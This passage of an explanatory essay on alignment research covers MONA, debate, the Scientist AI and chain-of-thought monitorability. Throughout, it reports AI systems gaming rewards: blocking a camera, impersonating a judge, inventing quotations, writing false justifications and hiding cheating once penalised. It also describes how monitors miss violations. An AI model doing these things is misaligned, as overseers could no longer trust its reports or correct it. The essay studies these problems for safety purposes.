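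The last setting was Camera Dropbox, a simple grid game in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA agent didn't. MONA finished the task less reliably when its forecasts were noisy, though letting it plan a few steps ahead could make up for the noise without bringing back the cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning and began testing learned forecasts.

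In all three settings, the reward that agents lost under MONA was reward the researchers didn't want them to earn. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much is lost when a plan is excellent but the overseer can't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss in such cases. Their example is "move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. An agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned the move, because the experts giving the forecasts would have rated it badly.

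MONA can provably improve on imitation. Suppose each forecast equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action. MONA then picks the best next action, assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Doing this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert does, and may earn more.

### Where the forecast comes from

The protection depends on keeping real results out of the forecast. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the rater's opinion with a trial run. A frozen model made a decision from the summary, and the summary was approved if the decision was right. The model being trained soon went back to signalling nationality, because the summary's tone influenced the frozen model too.

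Consulting better forecasters can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market on whether each summary will lead to a high score. Traders who notice the hidden signal will bet on success, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why the traders favored it. The safest option is to forecast whether the step would help the overseer finish the job personally, but that also restricts the AI most. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, without watching it do so.

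MONA doesn't stop harm that takes only one step. For example, a program in the programming task could recognise the ten test inputs and return the stored answers, or a chatbot could tell users what they want to hear. The AI also gains by misleading the overseer about the current step, and asking it to justify each step gives it more opportunities to mislead. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage.

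MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harmful multi-step plans. The agent may happen to carry out the first part of one because that part looks good on its own, or it may have picked up a tendency to cheat from other training. Farquhar and colleagues preferred to watch for cheating and correct it in the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for later systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

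### Two AIs and a judge

MONA needs an overseer who can judge a single step. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to work even when a step is too complicated for the overseer to judge directly. One AI proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides which is right. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

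Suppose one AI claims, based on a long simulation, that the river town's flood wall is high enough. Its opponent objects that the simulation underestimates the worst flood on record. The first AI cites a gauge reading, and the opponent replies that the council moved the gauge that year. The engineer can now settle the matter by checking the town's records, without understanding the simulation.

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption and treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. The oracle here is the person, whereas in Dai's proposal it was a powerful machine. Because human answers are scarce, the debate must use few of them. One AI writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it disputes,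 and the human judge rules on that step. The number of questions for the judge stays the same however long the argument is. In training an AI to write contracts, for example, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the work of the honest AI, which doesn't need to do much more than solve the problem. The results extend to judges whose answers vary at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related methods that use one AI and no opponent.

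The AI may find its answer by any kind of thinking, but it must then write out a complete argument in which a person could judge every step. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A recursive debate is much shorter. The first AI splits its claim into a few smaller claims, the opponent attacks one of them, and the first AI splits that one too, and so on until they reach a question the judge can answer. But a dishonest AI can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer.

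Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest AI claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. It has to guess again in the next round, with smaller ranges. By the end, the opponent will almost certainly be attacking a true claim, and will lose.

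Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. In their solution, one AI, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses in proportion if it is wrong. The AIs measure the error by splitting that part in turn, and only the last question goes to human judgement.

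For the enormous number, the estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range is 10% likely to contain the smaller factor. It therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. Suppose the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the prover can't find the factor either, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1, and wrong one time in ten and loses 0.9. Its average gain is

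0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator has admitted exactly as much ignorance as the prover has, so the prover can't profit from the obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average gain from false answers close to zero. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the amount is manageable if each claim has only a few parts. The bound on this computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

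An honest prover can also win if it can answer every part and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 links that fails if any link fails has a ρ of 100, so if each link fails 0.1% of the time, the whole argument could fail 10% of the time.

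The method rejects any claim that has no stable argument for it, even if the claim is true. False arguments should lose whether or not they are stable, so this limitation should make the method less capable but not less safe.

If training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, but the conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, which allows about five levels of splitting, 95% accuracy requires that the prover lack a stable argument on at most about one question in 400,000. The same limit applies to questions with parts it can't answer. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

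The theorem treats the judge's answer to the last question as true, so a falsehood that the judge believes can still pass, even if the debate leading up to that question goes well.

### Do debates help real judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, about a little-known development in science or technology, such as "mirror life". They debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

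| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then took a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. But the judges who decided alone started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. Confidence was informative, as 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right. Discussing the debate with other people before deciding made no further difference.

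Debate had a less consistent effect on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat one-sided argument in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

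In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough when nobody is training the debaters.

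### When the debaters learn to win

Training is a harder test because it gives the debaters many chances to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

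Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It claimed problems were flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating one of them about 90% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak. On a task without known answers, such as choosing a flood wall, developers couldn't tell when to stop training to keep the model from fooling the judge.

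This result depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

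The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, although the solver also began to write in capital letters and make accusations. Instructions to be honest didn't help much. Even when the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned during training to quibble with them, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

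The judge in these experiments ruled only on the final answer, so bad reasoning that reached a right answer could pass. A debate about the river town's wall would have the same problem. Suppose an AI favours one design because only a contractor it can influence can build it. If the council asks whether the wall will hold back the river, and it will, the AI can win by telling the truth. Its opponent could expose this motive only if it knew about the contractor and the question allowed it to say so. The engineer would then have to work out whether the accusation was true or another of the opponent's inventions.

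## Do today's language models have to reason in human terms?

The engineer would be more likely to discover such a motive by reading how the AI arrived at its design. Language models now make this partly possible, because they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like human thinking because the models learned to write from human text. But nothing in their later training requires them to think as people do.

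### Imitating everyone at once

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. This is imitation learning, with the people who wrote much of the public internet as demonstrators.

The model usually has to infer who is writing. Suppose a document begins "After last night's flood, the wall", and the model assigns a 70% probability to the author being a journalist and 30% to the author being an engineer. If journalists would continue with "collapsed" 20% of the time and engineers 5%, the model should give "collapsed" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 15.5%. After another sentence or two, the style will probably show which kind of author is writing, and the model's predictions will match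 that kind of author.

Christiano's copycat imitates a single user, who knows their own habits. A pretrained model can continue a text as a careful engineer, a swindler, or a robot in a novel would. Even perfect predictions would guarantee only that the model writes what some author might write, which rules out very little.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Someone writing a flood bulletin reads the river's height off a gauge, but a model that has seen only the first half of the bulletin has to predict the height. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a capable language model has to model the world as well as individual authors, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. Its model of the world is probably detailed near the author and vaguer further away.

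### Ordinary minds in large numbers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an AI that imitated only human goals and ways of thinking could surpass people, because it could run many copies of itself in parallel and the copies could communicate much faster than people do. For example, a thousand copies of the river town's engineer could each study one stretch of the river and send the others a full report within seconds, whereas real engineers might need months just to read that many reports.

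Wentworth's doubts about large organisations apply here as they do to HCH. But even if Dai is right that imitations can't be smarter than people, running many of them at high speed may be enough.

Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent with such abilities could be seriously dangerous even if it had only the self-preservation instinct or moral flaws of an ordinary person. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about human extinction, since one flawed person with a thousand fast copies could do a great deal of harm short of extinction.

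### Explaining people instead of copying them

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what people say, just as it would explain a gauge reading, rather than imitate them. Its world model would generate theories to explain its data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose that 80% of flood walls like the town's are safe. The engineer calls a safe wall safe 95% of the time but, when a council is short of money, also calls an unsafe wall safe 40% of the time. The engineer then says "it's safe" about 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%, of all such walls, and a perfect imitator would say it just as often. Given the engineer's statement that a wall is safe, a Scientist AI would estimate the chance that it is safe at 0.76/0.84, or about 90%. Imitation wouldn't lead a model to mention the remaining 10% chance that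 the wall is unsafe, because the engineer wouldn't mention it.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. For example, if the town had set a limit of 1% and the Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance that opening a sluice would flood the next village, it would block the opening. This approval gate uses predicted harm instead of predicted approval, so an AI can't get a plan through just by making it persuasive to the engineer. But an AI that searched through enough plans might still find one whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

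Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the Scientist AI from becoming an agent itself. A forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election affects how people vote. To remove any incentive to exploit this, the system could make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. Its training objective would also have a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it safer and more accurate.

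Bengio and colleagues present a research plan, argued without equations, that depends on the disputed claim that a system can predict agents, even deceptive ones, without being an agent. Taylor and Christiano thought that a good predictor of planners would probably contain a planner. They could all be right if the planning inside the system remains a calculation that doesn't influence what the system does, but somebody would have to show that training produces such a system.

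### Asking for a human author

Hubinger and colleagues had earlier suggested a way to use an ordinary pretrained model safely, by controlling whom it predicts. They compared the model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into text on the internet, and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded, and predicts what else it would record. For example, a prompt might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for that researcher's report a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered during that year.

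They hoped that a pure predictor would be myopic, choosing each output only because it was the best prediction. It wouldn't choose words to make later words easier to predict, much less try to change the world for that purpose. They considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

The main danger they saw was that the model might predict what another AI would write. This becomes more likely as developers ask for better work, because a human author becomes less plausible. Suppose the prompt is for a flood plan better than almost any that people have written. The model might start with a 1% probability that an AI wrote the plan. If an AI would be 200 times as likely as a person to write one that good, the probability rises to 2/(2 + 0.99), or about 67%. The model would then probably write what it predicts an AI would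 write, and if it predicts a hostile AI, the plan may be hostile too.

Developers also can't simply tell the model that the author is human. They can supply only observations, such as a byline or a date before capable AI existed, and the model may treat the byline as false. For example, anyone can type "New York Times" above an article that the newspaper never published.

The same worry applies to written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a language model is a predictor, its chain of thought is only as trustworthy as the reasoner it predicts at each step. They thought this picture applied fairly directly to models prompted to reason in writing, but weren't sure it fit models trained with human feedback.

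### What reinforcement learning changed

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote this in January 2023, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make a model's answers match people's preferences. They now also use it to train the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

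Pretraining makes a model more likely to write what people have written, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write whatever helped it reach a high-scoring answer. If listing rivers in alphabetical order somehow helped a model solve equations, reinforcement learning would strengthen that habit, even though no mathematician works that way. A KL penalty would keep the model's writing closer to human text, but developers sometimes leave it out.

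So it may no longer make sense to ask whom the model is predicting. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns in *An Alien Mind* against assuming that machine intelligence follows human principles by default, or that it extends them to new situations as a person would. Pachocki describes two ways developers now try to give models good values. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The other, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, is to try to keep the model in an "aligned" part of what it learned from human text.

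Pachocki objects that the second method may stop working after further training. If a model that generally thinks well-meaning thoughts has to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objectives, and its reasoning would still sound like a decent person's.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment with a less bleak but stranger result. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks. In conversations unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be prompted to do such things when it was told it would be graded and the grader was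 plainly visible.

So the model kept its earlier character after reinforcement learning but gained a second way of behaving, and the situation determined which one appeared. This is only one model, but it suggests that developers can't use how a model talks to people at other times to infer how it will reason when pursuing a score.

### Written reasoning as a partial bottleneck

Most language models have to write down some of their reasoning because of how they work, although reinforcement learning doesn't require that reasoning to be humanlike. A model passes information up through a stack of layers to produce each token. When it works on later tokens, it can use its earlier internal calculations, but this only moves information further up the stack. To use a result from the top layer at the bottom again, the model has to write that result down.

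Suppose a model has 100 layers. If it answers immediately, a chain of calculation can be at most 100 layers long. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, a chain can run through up to 100,000 layers, but a result can return to the first layer only as a written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state contains thousands of numbers.

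*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. If a task is hard enough, the model has to write out its reasoning because it can't do all the steps in one pass. It may also tend to do so on easier tasks because of how it was trained.

Whether a model needs to reason in human terms or only tends to matters for safety, because training can remove a tendency without making the model less capable. If a model can tell which of two pumps is broken without writing anything down, it doesn't need its written explanation, and it could leave out a bad motive for choosing one of them. If it has to plan forty repairs that depend on one another, it has to work out some of the plan in the text. Deleting the text would leave the first answer unchanged but ruin the second. The chain of thought is therefore a bottleneck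 only for tasks that the model can't do without it, and there are fewer of these for a better model, which can do more in one pass.

OpenAI's measurements fit this account. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The conference version, *Monitoring Monitorability*, adds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Two large training runs did little harm to monitorability on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, such as science questions with the answer hinted at in the prompt, the chains of thought became shorter and less informative to monitors during training.

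### Readable text, unfamiliar reasoning

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text only has to be useful to the model. Unlike HCH, a chain of thought can include any step the model can express in tokens, and the words may not serve the same function for the model as they do for a reader.

Gekhman and Herzig (2026) found in *Thinking to recall* that models recalled simple facts better if they wrote something first, even though the task seems to need no reasoning. One cause is familiar from human experience, since writing down related facts primes the right answer. The other has no obvious human counterpart. The extra tokens gave the models more opportunity to compute internally, and this benefit did not depend on the tokens' content, so a reader who treated them as an argument would misunderstand their function.

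A model's written reasoning can also omit what decided its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models by giving them hints about the answers to test questions, then looking at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

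These percentages may understate how informative the text is. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful by other measures. Similarly, a person who glances at the answer and then works towards it leaves a misleading record, but may still have taken the steps they wrote down.

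A more worrying result comes from a simulated security test by the British government, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the difference. The chain of thought may have contained plausible reasons for actions that the reviewer would otherwise have flagged. However, other researchers have found cases where the written reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

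### When training reaches the text

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains why developers shouldn't directly penalise bad reasoning in a model's chain of thought. Models trained on programming tasks often stated openly in their reasoning that they were going to cheat. When OpenAI penalised these "bad thoughts", most of the cheating continued, but the models hid their intent.

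Google described a similar case in October 2026. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a high score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. This account comes from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that appears in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

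| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the problem was getting slightly better. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors so that it can keep using them to read the model's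 reasoning, according to a passage of the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Such accidents don't always do measurable damage. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading pressure would make chains of thought less useful. The amount of pressure may explain why Google's run turned out differently, but nobody has established how much pressure causes damage.

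Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards alone can make reasoning harder to monitor. One cause it lists is that training that changes how a model writes answers can also change how it writes reasoning. This would be hard to avoid because the same model writes both.

Developers of language models face a harder choice than the designers of HCH or MONA, whose methods depend on human judgement of individual steps. Rewarding a model for written reasoning that people approve of may produce approved text that no longer shows the model's actual reasoning. If developers neither reward nor penalise the text, it remains more useful as evidence, but nothing pushes the reasoning towards human methods.

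### Reasoning in vectors

A model could avoid the limits of words by doing more of its reasoning in its internal state, which is made up of vectors (long lists of numbers). One way is to send information from a later layer back to an earlier one before producing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* traces this design to 2025 work by Geiping and colleagues, whose model could run its layers repeatedly to reason for longer without writing anything.

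OpenAI adopted a form of the technique, called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run. Such a model may also write less. Astra can often answer fairly easy problems directly, and its chains of thought on harder ones are shorter than those of earlier models.

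In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model completed a task 10% of the time, Astra would complete it about 49% of the time. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, so monitoring may have become harder mostly on tasks that need little reasoning.

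Fortune (2026) reported that the design alarmed safety researchers, and that Pachocki and others at OpenAI replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. According to Pachocki, a calculation in Astra passes through at most about twice as many layers per token as one in GPT-4. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model would also need less written reasoning.

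Both points seem right about Astra. On a problem that takes thousands of written tokens, nearly all the long chains of reasoning still depend on the text, even with twice as many layers per token. But the technique is easy to extend. A model that used its 100 layers fifty times could carry out 5,000 layers of calculation before it produced a word. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose a measure called "opaque serial depth", which estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing any of it down.

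The length of the text isn't a good substitute for such a measure. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests on eight tasks of two open models called Ouro, which also reuse their layers. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount regardless of how many times they used the layers. When the researchers raised the number of passes from four to eight, changes in the length of the reasoning didn't significantly predict changes in how well a monitor could use it.

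Unwritten reasoning would probably be growing even without loops. Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even when they don't reason in writing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, but it rewards accurate predictions whatever internal calculation produces them, so that calculation doesn't have to resemble human reasoning. As the model gets better at prediction, it can do more calculation between one word and the next, where the text contains no record of the author's thinking to imitate.

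Developers can still keep more of the reasoning in writing. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, reporting on OpenAI's research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach the same answer, which raises costs for a company that handles millions of requests.
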